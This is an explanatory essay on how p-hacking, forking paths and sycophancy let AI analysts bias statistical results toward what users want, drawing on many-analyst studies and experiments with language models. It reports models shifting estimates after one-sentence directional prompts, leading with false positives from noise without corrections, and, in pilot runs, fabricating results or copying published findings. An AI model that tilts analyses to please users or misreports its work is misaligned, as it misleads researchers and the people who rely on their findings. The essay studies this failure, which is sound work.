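# How AI assistants can bias statistical analysis toward a desired result

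## Statistical tests, analytic choices and AI models that please their users

Researchers now hand much of their statistical analysis to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write analysis code, run it and describe the output. Analysing data to find out, for example, whether a drug works involves many choices that have no single right solution, and different choices can give different answers. A model that tends to make choices that favour the result its user hopes for can therefore shift the answer without making any error that a reader could identify.

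### Reading a statistical result

Suppose a school gives extra tutoring to 100 of 200 pupils, chosen at random. On a later test the tutored pupils average 73 points and the others 70, so the effect estimate is 3 points. A different 200 pupils would have given a somewhat different estimate, and the standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary from sample to sample. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference is √(10²/100 + 10²/100), or about 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.2 to 5.8 points. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of repeated studies.

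The p-value, about 0.03 here, is the probability of a result at least this extreme if tutoring had no effect and the researchers had fixed their analysis in advance. People often misread it as the probability that tutoring does nothing. Most fields call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result for an effect that does not exist, and at that threshold 5% of studies of a programme that has no effect will produce one. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. If tutoring truly adds 3 points, this study had a power of only about 56%, and it would have needed about 175 pupils per group to reach the customary 80%.

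The condition that the analysis be fixed in advance is easy to overlook. Suppose the difference had been 2.5 points, with a p-value of 0.08, and five tutored pupils had skipped most of their sessions and scored ten points below their group's average. Leaving them out would seem reasonable, and it would raise the difference to 3 points and make it significant.

### P-hacking and forking paths

Analytic flexibility is the range of defensible analyses that a dataset and research question allow. A specification is one complete set of choices about the outcome, sample, control variables, model and method of inference. A researcher is p-hacking if they try specifications until one gives the result they want, then report it as if it were the only one they tried.

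Most researchers would deny p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the best result. Gelman and Loken (2013) believe them, but argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the p-value can mislead anyway. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analytic choices. A researcher who has preregistered, meaning publicly committed to a plan before the results can be known, uses the same φ whatever the data turn out to be. A p-hacker computes the test for many values of φ. In a third case, written T(y; φ(y)), the researcher runs a single test, but her choice of test depends on the data. If the data had been different, she would have run another test that looked just as reasonable.

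Gelman and Loken give the example of a researcher who expects Democrats to do better at a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans at one about the military. An effect only among men would fit her theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might respond more to context. After seeing the data, she can also decide how to treat independents and where to divide a seven-point scale of party identification. Gelman and Loken found the same pattern in published work. In a paper on men's upper-body strength and their views on redistribution, the key result for American subjects was not significant until the researchers dropped two survey items that had proved unreliable in the United States. Dropping the items may have been right, but the researchers made that decision after seeing the data.

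A p-value is a statement about data nobody observed, so anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about how they would have analysed other data. Having run only one comparison is therefore not a defence. Gelman repeated this point in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018) and added that decisions made while cleaning the data count as much as the choice of test. These choices matter most when effects are small and measurements are noisy. With a large effect and a large sample, most of them lead to the same conclusion.

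### Many teams, one dataset

Many-analyst studies, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data, show how widely analyses can differ. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference, and the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their results.

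Some of that spread probably comes from ambiguity in the question. "More likely" could refer to the raw difference in red cards, or to the difference between players who hold the same position and spend as long on the pitch. These are different estimands (the exact quantities an analyst is trying to estimate).

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The organisers promised every participant co-authorship whatever the result, to remove any incentive to look for an effect. The estimates from the teams' 1,253 models still ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A quarter were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive,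 and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew two conclusions, making 89 in total. In 54 of these the teams rejected the hypothesis, in 23 they supported it, and in 12 they said the data could not test it. The organisers catalogued 107 common decisions and surveyed the researchers' skills and attitudes, but together these factors left about 95% of the variation in estimates unexplained.

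Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thought the alarm was overdone. He argued that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since they had six measures of policy support and several of immigration, and that most of their estimates lay in a narrow band around zero, much as in the published study they had started from. Another concern is that organisers pick questions on which analysts are bound to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) addresses this with a random sample of 100 published studies, each reanalysed by at least five people. In that sample, 34% of the reanalyses came close to the original effect size, 74% reached the original conclusion, and 2% found the opposite effect. Conclusions from experiments held up better than those from observational data. Flexibility is therefore common, but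 in ordinary research it more often makes a finding disappear than reverses it.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the immigration data to test whether analysts tend to find the results they want, which the evidence above does not show. Participants had stated before the analysis began whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws. Of the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. Five design choices, such as whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow and which countries to include, accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap in average estimates between the two groups. Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 analysis missed this because it held the specification constant when testing for ideology,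 which removes any effect ideology has through the choice of specification.

The finding is disputed. Only nine of the 71 teams with numerical results counted as anti-immigration, and the camps' average estimates barely differ until one adjusts for the researchers' academic disciplines. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) report that Borjas and Breznau's coding of those disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of them at odds with the ideology hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant when those teams are included. According to a blog post on the exchange, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl fitted 84 models and found a significant effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two similar ones. Borjas and Breznau had fitted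 883 models and found an effect in 88% of them, at a looser significance threshold of 0.10. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) makes a cruder comparison by splitting the teams into thirds according to their views. It finds that 28% of estimates from the anti-immigration third were negative and significant, compared with 25% from the neutral third.

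The dispute has itself become a small many-analyst study, with researchers drawing different conclusions from the same data. Human analysts clearly disagree, but the evidence that their politics influences their results is suggestive at best. This dataset could not settle the question because nobody can randomly assign researchers' convictions. An experimenter can do that with a language model by changing a sentence in the prompt.

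### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to make its output less accurate by fitting it to what the user believes or wants. A model that drops a wrong answer after a sound objection is not being sycophantic, because the change does not reduce accuracy.

The usual explanation is how the models are trained. After a model learns to predict text, developers tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. Developers then adjust the language model toward replies with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the idealised case, the tuned model gives reply y to prompt x with probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), where π₀ is the model before tuning, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the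 penalty.

Under this formula, tuning can greatly amplify a small preference among the raters. Suppose they pick a reply that agrees with the user over an otherwise equal one 60% of the time. On the standard assumption that the gap in reward equals the log-odds of being picked, agreement adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the reward. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply over the other by about 58.

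*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case of RLHF, with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and attributes sycophancy to the raters' preferences rather than to a faulty reward model. If that is right, more ratings from the same kind of people would not fix it. Real training only approximates these conditions, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Statistical work probably makes the problem worse, because a rater can see at once whether a reply agrees with the user but may have no way to tell whether a regression is sound.

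Researchers first measured AI models' tendency to please their users several years ago. Perez and colleagues added invented user biographies to questions and recorded whether models' answers moved toward the views such a user would hold. Sharma and colleagues challenged models on answers they had already given. The problem came to public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it endorsed obviously wrong claims.

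Sycophancy persists, but it now varies widely between models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 short exchanges, most of them about everyday moral questions. When the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in a matched exchange without that statement. Claude Opus 5 showed no such increase. GPT-5 mini shifted by under 5 points when the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another. Across ten of the models, the effect of a stated opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers split nearly evenly than on those it always answered the same way. That last result is probably the most relevant to data analysis, which often involves choosing between two defensible options, though findings from moral questions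 may not carry over neatly to regression models.

Long exchanges may make the problem worse. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six older models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the answers, and contradicting the model outright changed 15% to 34%. The paper reports that contradiction lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average, but its own counts of right answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected imply a drop about twice as large, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

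### What an AI analyst does

An AI analyst is a language model that writes and runs analysis code over many steps and reports a result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a typical setup. The AI analyst receives a dataset, a hypothesis in plain language, an estimand, a Python session, a command line and a file editor. It has up to 250 messages or an hour. It chooses how to clean the data, treat missing values, select control variables and fit the statistical model. It must deliver its code, an estimate with a confidence interval and p-value, a written report, and a verdict on whether the analysis supports the hypothesis.

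With the tutoring data, such a system might list the columns, count the missing scores, fit a regression and read the output. It might then add last year's marks as a control, or drop the pupils who skipped their sessions, and fit the model again. Every result it prints becomes part of the text from which it generates the next step. Unless someone has fixed the plan beforehand, this is almost by construction Gelman and Loken's φ(y), even if nobody tells the system to cheat. Bertran and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that repeated passes over the same data can produce overfitting, where a model fits the accidents of one sample, even when each step looks sound. They also saw cruder failures in pilot runs, where some AI analysts reported results they had made up and others repeated the published red-card findings instead of analysing the file.

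### Where a wish can enter

A user's hopes can bias the result as early as the planning stage, before anyone has collected data. A teacher who writes "we want to show that tutoring works" is using directional framing, which is wording that reveals the result she wants without changing the data or the question. A model that picks up on this framing may propose the outcome most likely to show a change, or a comparison group that makes the programme look good.

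The choice of specification can also bias the result. Excluding the five absentees and including them are both defensible, so a model that can infer which choice its user would prefer can produce a reasonable justification for it. Trying several specifications and keeping the one with the most favorable result raises the false positive rate well above 5%.

The desired result can also influence how an assistant interprets the final numbers. An estimate of 3 points with an interval from 0.2 to 5.8 supports "tutoring raises achievement" about as well as "the benefit may be too small to matter". Human analysts also differ widely in how they interpret results. In the immigration study, the share of a team's own tests that backed its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in what teams concluded. Rerunning the code would reproduce every number in such a report but would not reveal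 that the conclusion was biased.

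## How choosing among analyses creates false findings

The more specifications an analyst searches through, the further the false positive rate rises above 5%, though it rises less when the specifications are similar to one another.

### Independent tests

Suppose tutoring has no effect, and a school tests it on several outcomes that are unrelated to one another. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that two tests both find nothing is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that k tests all find nothing is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, or 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. With 14 or more tests, a false positive is more likely than not.

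The number of pupils does not appear in this formula because, when there is no effect, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the sample. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated 12 ways of p-hacking in *Big little lies*. With ten uncorrelated outcomes to choose from, about 40% of their simulated studies produced a false positive, and the rate was no lower with groups of 300 people than with groups of 30. A larger sample does make the spurious estimate smaller, because it shrinks the standard error.

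### Specifications that resemble one another

Specifications within one study are rarely independent, because they reuse the same pupils and mostly the same scores. If the tutored group happened to contain stronger pupils, nearly every specification will show a benefit. This overlap limits how much an analyst can gain by searching among specifications.

The Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error. The 3-point tutoring estimate has a Z of about 2.1. With no true effect, Z varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It is above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, 2.5% of the time and below −1.96 another 2.5% of the time.

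If the Z-statistics of 100 specifications all have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, each Z is the sum of luck shared by all 100, which makes up 0.9 of the variance, and luck specific to that specification, which makes up the other 0.1. Choosing among specifications cannot change the shared part. The specific part has a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.32. The largest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 averages 2.51, so picking the specification with the largest Z adds √0.1 × 2.51, or about 0.8, to Z on average.

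The reported Z therefore varies around 0.8 instead of 0, with a standard deviation still just under 1. A further increase of about 1.2 is enough to pass 1.96, and this happens about 11% of the time. The false positive rate in the wanted direction is thus more than four times the usual 2.5%, even though the 100 specifications give nearly the same results. If the analyst would welcome an effect in either direction, the rate is about 22%.

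The same calculation for other cases gives these chances of a significant result in the wanted direction when there is no effect:

| Specifications tried | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| 100 | 92% | 40% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 67% | 16% |

Trying more near-copies of one analysis soon adds little to the false positive rate. At a correlation of 0.9, going from 100 specifications to 1,000 raises the rate only from 11% to 16%. Trying analyses that differ more from one another raises it much more. The simulations by Stefan and Schönbrodt follow this pattern. Switching between a t-test and its common substitutes raised the false positive rate only to about 7.5%, while retesting within each of two subgroups, such as men and women, raised it to just over 10%.

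### Four common freedoms

Psychologists took these numbers seriously after Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated choices that many of them made routinely, in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). The basic design compared two groups of 20 people with no true difference between them, and each scenario used 15,000 simulated samples. When researchers measured two related outcomes and could report either one or their average, the false positive rate was 9.5%. It was 7.7% when they added ten people per group if the first test was not significant, 11.7% when they could choose whether and how to include gender in the analysis, and 12.6% when they ran three conditions and could drop one.

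None of these rates looks disastrous alone, but the first two freedoms together gave 14.4%, the first three gave 30.9%, and all four gave 60.7%. The rate climbs steeply because the choices multiply. Three versions of the outcome and three ways of treating gender already make nine analyses, and all four freedoms together allow roughly 70.

Repeatedly testing the data as they come in can also create false findings, even if the method of analysis stays the same. In another simulation, a researcher started with ten people per group, ran a test each time they added one person to each group, and stopped when the result was significant or each group reached 50. This produced a false positive 22% of the time.

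Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show that this can produce a significant result for an impossible effect, a song changing its listeners' ages. They randomly assigned 20 students to hear either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After the researchers adjusted for the fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.040.

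The paper describes about 30 psychology articles in which researchers discarded reaction times as "too slow" at cut-offs ranging from one second to five, or at two or three standard deviations from the mean. Any of these rules is defensible. The paper does not blame dishonesty, because people tend to resolve such ambiguity in their own favour and believe the reasons they give.

### Real effects come out too large

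Selection also distorts estimates of real effects. Suppose tutoring truly adds 1 point, and the standard error is 1.4 points as before. An estimate in the right direction must be at least 2.8 points to be significant, which is nearly three times the true effect. Across many such studies, these significant estimates average about 3.4 points. This happens even when the researcher runs a single preregistered test, as long as people pay attention only to significant results.

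The problem is worst when power is low. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites Gelman and Carlin's example of a study with 6% power, in which significant results overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% of them have the wrong sign. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) reports that a significant result from a study of median power exaggerates the effect by a factor of 2.9. A stricter threshold may even make the problem worse because it lowers power, according to *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020). If the tutoring study had to reach p < 0.005, only estimates of about 4 points or more would count as significant.

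Searching adds to the exaggeration. If 100 specifications all estimate the same 1-point effect and their estimates have a correlation of 0.9, picking the largest adds an average of 0.8 standard errors, or 1.1 points. The chosen estimate therefore averages 2.1 points even without a significance threshold. The chance of reporting a significant benefit also rises, from about 11% to 32%. This makes the study look more sensitive, but a school that relies on the result will greatly overestimate the benefit of tutoring.

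### Why a correction needs the number of tries

The best-known remedy for multiple testing is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It remains valid when the tests are correlated, but is then stricter than necessary. For the 100 specifications above, it would require a Z of about 3.5, but about 2.7 would be enough to bring the rate of false positives in the desired direction back to 2.5%.

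The correction can be applied only by someone who knows how many tests were run. A p-value of 0.01 remains significant after correction if the analyst ran four tests, but not if she ran six. Even an honest count may be too low, because it leaves out the analyses she would have run if the data had looked different, as Gelman and Loken argue in their work on forking paths.

This problem is easy to see in AI analysts, because researchers can rerun them on altered data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol a well-known dataset on fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. They asked it for the most statistically compelling finding it could defend. The model reported an effect with a p-value of 0.027. It counted 26 specifications and corrected for them with Holm's method, a refinement of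 Bonferroni's, which raised the p-value to 0.70.

The count of 26 depended partly on chance in the data. In 200 further runs with the restaurants' states shuffled, the model's count ranged from 12 to 1,252. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on random subsets of the restaurants, between a quarter and just over a third of the runs chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. The list was therefore too short to make the correction valid, even though correcting for 26 analyses was enough to erase the finding. Across the reruns the model chose 129 distinct analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for only 38 would have raised the p-value to 1.

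*Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) shows that estimates of statistically significant effects still tend to be too large when the tests are validly corrected for multiple comparisons. This happens even if researchers publish every estimate, because readers focus on the significant ones.

A reader of the final report usually can't tell how many analyses were tried. The report describes one regression with sensible controls, and the code reproduces its result. In an experiment in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each AI analyst fitted 100 specifications and chose one to report. Reviewers saw about as much detail on the chosen specification as a typical publication gives. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most of the human experts who judged a sample of 40 passed 31 of them. Those verdicts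 may well have been right, because a specification can be defensible even when it was chosen for its result.

### What an AI analyst changes

Human p-hacking has practical limits. Stefan and Schönbrodt assumed in their simulations that researchers do not automate the search and know only a few methods for each step. They did not try every combination of control variables because that would have required automation. Ten possible controls allow 1,024 combinations. The damage may be modest within such limits. Head, Holman and colleagues used text-mining to look for p-hacking in published research for *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (2015). They found it widespread but judged its effect weak compared with the real effects under study.

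An AI analyst removes most of these limits. A run of 100 specifications cost Miao and colleagues about $1.68. The low price matters, but the table above suggests that variety among the specifications matters more. A model that knows dozens of outlier rules and can propose a rationale for any subgroup will produce more varied specifications, which are more likely to yield at least one false positive than the same number of small variations.

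Gunsilius and colleagues tested four current models on simulated trials of an employment programme in which every true effect was zero. They asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged the models to explore. The share of reports that led with a significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for GPT-6-Luna. In those reports, the median number of tests the models said they had run was between 90 and 378, depending on the model. With 90 independent tests, the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one false positive, so nearly every dataset probably contained a false positive to report. What a model does with its test results also matters. The number of tests does not explain the differences between models, because Opus reported running the most tests but led with a significant result least often.

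Three of the four models gave corrected p-values for nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report. But the opening of the report, which may be all a hurried reader sees, gave them for only 7% to 25% of those findings, depending on the model.

The other change is that the assistant supplies a fluent explanation for each finding. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, randomly generated data on five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour for 100 people. He asked whether there were any interesting patterns. Claude replied that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019), and supplied a graph. Postgraduates did not quite fit the trend, and Claude suggested that they might have more flexible schedules.

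When Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many things Claude had compared, Claude counted about 25 tests and raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.475. It also admitted picking the two most extreme education groups after seeing the pattern. With 25 independent tests on noise, the smallest p-value will be 0.019 or lower 38% of the time. Claude could do this arithmetic when asked, but Kucharski knew what to ask because he knew the data were noise.

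A fresh session with the same data produced three new findings, each with a paragraph on why it mattered. One linked more screen time to fewer steps among young adults but to more steps among people over 70. Claude suggested that screen use in old age might be a sign of general engagement, and that public health messages might be missing this. Another finding was that women reported twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. A Bonferroni correction would not have removed this finding, because multiplying the p-value by 55, the number of pairs among the 11 variables, gives only 0.0055. Kucharski does not say which test was used, so it is unclear whether the random data were unusually misleading or the test did not suit them.

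## Asking the question and planning the study

Kucharski asked Claude an open question about his random data. Many users instead name the result they hope to find, and that alone can change the estimate they get.

### Asking for a particular result

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, measured the effect of such requests using simulated data, so they knew the right answer. Their dataset gives monthly prices from 2014 to 2018 for six departments at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merge in 2016. Merging eventually raises prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, but has no effect in oncology, orthopaedics or paediatrics. The increases begin 5 to 12 months after the merger and take up to two years to reach full size.

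Prices in the simulation rise by 0.3% a month everywhere, so even without a merger they would be about 9% higher on average after January 2016 than before. A simple before-and-after comparison would count that increase as part of the merger's effect. The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at hospitals that did not merge from the change at those that did.

Even then, the answer depends on the period. At the end of 2018, the average effect across all six departments is 4.17%. The average over all months since the merger is lower because it includes the early months, when prices had barely changed. The estimate for that average is 1.8% with a standard regression and 2.2% with a method that allows for hospitals merging at different times.

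Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which could run code. The neutral prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". In the other two prompts, the user wanted to show either that hospitals raise prices or that they do not. Each model received each prompt 30 times, or 15 times for Google's models, which cost far more to run. Allen and Peterson then repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, producing 2,160 responses in total. GPT-5.2 extracted the estimates and methods from anonymised responses. A research assistant checked 46 of these responses and almost always agreed with what it had extracted.

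Among the strongest models, asking for an increase generally produced larger estimates, and asking for no increase moved estimates toward zero. The shift toward zero was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the newest models tested.

The choice of method changed too. Models were generally most likely when the prompt was neutral to use fixed effects, which remove stable differences between hospitals. Few models allowed for the gradual build-up of the price increases, and those that did were mostly stronger models responding to the request to show an increase. In these cases the request may have improved the analysis, because the build-up is real and an analyst has to model it to get near 4.17%.

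One objection is that a user who writes "I want to show" may be asking for an argument rather than an answer. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present its findings charitably, or suggest other analyses, without changing its estimate. That seems right, but they did not record whether the models warned users that the data supported the opposite conclusion, and a clear warning would make a slanted analysis much less harmful.

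They also tried only one wording of each request, and a change in wording can alter a model's answers even when it expresses no wish. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording of a choice between two options raised the share of responses picking one of them from 4.3% to 68.8%. This sensitivity could account for some of the change in the merger estimates, but it does not easily explain why the estimates tended to move in whichever direction the user asked for.

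### Whether more accurate models bend more

Allen and Peterson claim that the models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted most when asked to show no increase. They call this accuracy intelligence and the shift a lack of integrity, and suggest that a model that can find more ways to analyse the data also has more ways to please the user. The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the evidence that the models shift.

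Allen and Peterson's accuracy score is based on a model's typical error in each department, averaged over the six. A model that always reported no effect would be wrong by 8, 10 and 7 points in the affected departments and correct in the others, for an average error of 4.17 points. A model that reported 1.8% for every department, the result of a competent overall analysis, would also average 4.17 points. The best models in their chart have errors of around 4 points. The score therefore barely distinguishes a good overall analysis from a failure to find anything. It mainly identifies models that report effects far too large.

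The integrity score has a different problem. For each department, Allen and Peterson calculate

(N − P) / N,

where N is the model's average estimate under the neutral prompt and P is its average when asked to show no increase. They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, average the six ratios and reverse the sign. A score of 0 means that the estimates did not change, and −1 means that they fell to zero.

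In the three unaffected departments, N should be close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable. A trivial change in a model's oncology estimate, from 0.1% to −0.1%, would give a ratio of 2, while a drop in its cardiology estimate from 8% to 4% would give only 0.5. A move from −0.1% to −0.3% would count as resistance to the user, with a ratio of −2. But this instability probably does not explain the results, since the scores in the chart lie roughly between −1 and 0.2. Many responses may have given only an overall estimate, in which case all six ratios would be the same.

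A more serious concern is that a model's neutral estimate affects how far its answer can shift toward the desired result. If the desired result is no effect, a model that already finds none when asked neutrally can't move any closer, and it gets a perfect integrity score for finding no effect again. A model that mistakes the general rise in prices for an effect of the merger may report a 9% increase, which is hard to describe as no increase, while an estimate of 1.8% is much easier to dismiss as negligible.

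Allen and Peterson also counted every "no effect" conclusion as an estimate of zero. A model could run the same regression under both prompts, get 1.8% both times, and still be scored as 1.8% under one prompt and zero under the other because it described the result differently. Some of the measured shift may therefore come from how models interpret results rather than how they analyse data. The scoring rule also means that models with modest estimates would tend to score well on accuracy and badly on integrity, even if they were no more sycophantic than the others.

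Allen and Peterson's third measure is inconclusive. It awards up to nine points for sound methods, a plausible overall estimate and identifying the right departments. The best models lost the most points under pressure, but they also had the most points to lose, and a model that concludes "no effect" automatically loses most of the points for results.

The shift in the raw estimates does not depend on any of these scores. Given the same data, leading models from early 2026 reported much smaller effects after a one-sentence change to the request. The version with shops gave similar results, but it used the same numbers under different labels, so the finding still rests on a single simulated dataset. That dataset contains a real effect, so the experiment is better evidence that models will play down an effect than that they will invent one.

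It is still unclear whether greater capability makes models more pliable. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any model in the merger experiment, held firm in Huang and Zhang's test on moral questions, while the smaller GPT-5 mini did not.

### Choosing a hypothesis

A teacher who wants to show that tutoring works needs a hypothesis that the data could contradict. An agreeable assistant might suggest "tutoring benefits pupils who engage with it". This sounds more precise, but if the tutored pupils do no better than the others, she can say that too few of them engaged. The assistant might also tell her that her hypothesis is probably true.

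Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, tested how well ChatGPT can tell which hypotheses research will support. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. In 2025, GPT-5 mini matched the articles' findings 80% of the time overall, but only 16.4% of the time for hypotheses that the original research had not supported. GPT-3.5's rate on those hypotheses was 13.6% a year earlier.

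These figures imply that at least 76% of the hypotheses had support in the original articles, since otherwise GPT-5 mini could not have reached 80% overall. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have done about as well. Cicek and colleagues adjust for chance by assuming that a guesser would be right half the time, which reduces the 80% to 60%. An adjustment that accounts for how many hypotheses had support and how often the model answered "true" reduces it to at most about 23%.

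The assistant may answer "true" for reasons other than flattery. The prompt did not say which answer the user wanted, and journals mostly publish hypotheses that were supported, so "true" is a reasonable guess for a published hypothesis. Some of the unsupported hypotheses may also be true, if the original studies were too small to detect the effect. Whatever the reason, an assistant that endorses five out of six hypotheses that later fail gives someone planning a study almost no warning. The tests used free versions of ChatGPT, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, so newer or larger models may do better.

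Cicek and colleagues advise users to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In 2025, GPT-5 mini gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 13% of the hypotheses and was wrong all ten times on another 14%. Comparing answers would therefore have exposed only about half of the hypotheses it got wrong at least once.

### Building the answer into the design

Allen and Peterson gave their models finished data, so their experiment did not test decisions about how to collect it. The case that an agreeable assistant would bias those decisions rests on general evidence of sycophancy, especially Huang and Zhang's finding that models give way most on questions where their own answers are evenly split. Many planning decisions are questions like this. That evidence does not measure how often assistants bias a plan, but simple arithmetic shows how much damage a biased plan could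 do.

Suppose that tutoring teaches pupils nothing. A standard test would probably show this, but ratings by teachers who know which pupils were tutored might not, and a test made up of exercises that the tutors had practised with their pupils might not either. An assistant could defend the ratings because teachers notice things that tests miss, and it could defend the test of practised exercises because a test should match what pupils were taught. It could also list several outcomes without naming the main one, which leaves the teacher free to pick one after seeing the results.

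A poor comparison group can do more damage. If the school tutors volunteers and compares them with everyone else, the volunteers might score 3 points higher anyway because they are keener. With that difference, the school would find a significant benefit from useless tutoring 56% of the time with 100 pupils in each group, and 99% of the time with 400. A larger sample makes a biased comparison look more convincing. An assistant could recommend volunteers for respectable reasons, such as that they are cheaper to recruit or that it seems unfair to turn keen pupils away.

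The right sample size depends on how large an effect the researcher expects. The tutoring study needs about 175 pupils per group for 80% power if tutoring adds 3 points, but only 63 if it adds 5. An assistant that adopts the teacher's optimistic view may assume 5. If the true effect is 3, the smaller study has only 39% power, and any significant benefit it finds will be an overestimate. The smaller study would also help someone who hopes to show that tutoring is a waste of money, because it would fail to find a significant benefit 61% of the time.

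A plan should also say when data collection will end. Continuing "until the result is clear" lets the researcher test repeatedly, as in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues. Even five equally spaced tests at the usual 0.05 threshold give her a false positive rate of about 14%. There may be good reasons to test early, such as to end a trial that is clearly working, but she would need a stricter threshold of about 0.016 at each of the five tests to keep the overall rate at 5%. An assistant could easily recommend the early tests without mentioning the stricter threshold.

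Rules for excluding participants can favour the wanted result even if the researcher fixes them in advance. Suppose a fifth of the tutored pupils skip most of their sessions, and these pupils would have scored 10 points below the rest of their group with or without tutoring. Excluding them is easy to justify as a way of studying pupils who received the programme, but it raises the tutored group's average by 2 points. Pupils in the comparison group have no sessions to skip, so the weaker ones stay in. The school would then credit the tutoring with a 2-point benefit even if it had no effect.

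Any of these plans can still give a biased result if the researcher preregisters it, follows it exactly and runs a single test. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove the bias caused by the teachers' ratings, the volunteers or the missing pupils, because that bias comes from the comparison itself.

### Asking a model to review the plan

A researcher might ask a model to criticise her plan or choose between two alternatives. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten experienced researchers scored them. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. They estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. No other model did clearly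 better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models on more general tests.

These results measure agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would have worked. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and before Baig and colleagues selected the confident judgements. Each model's margin of error is also about ten percentage points, so the differences between models mean little.

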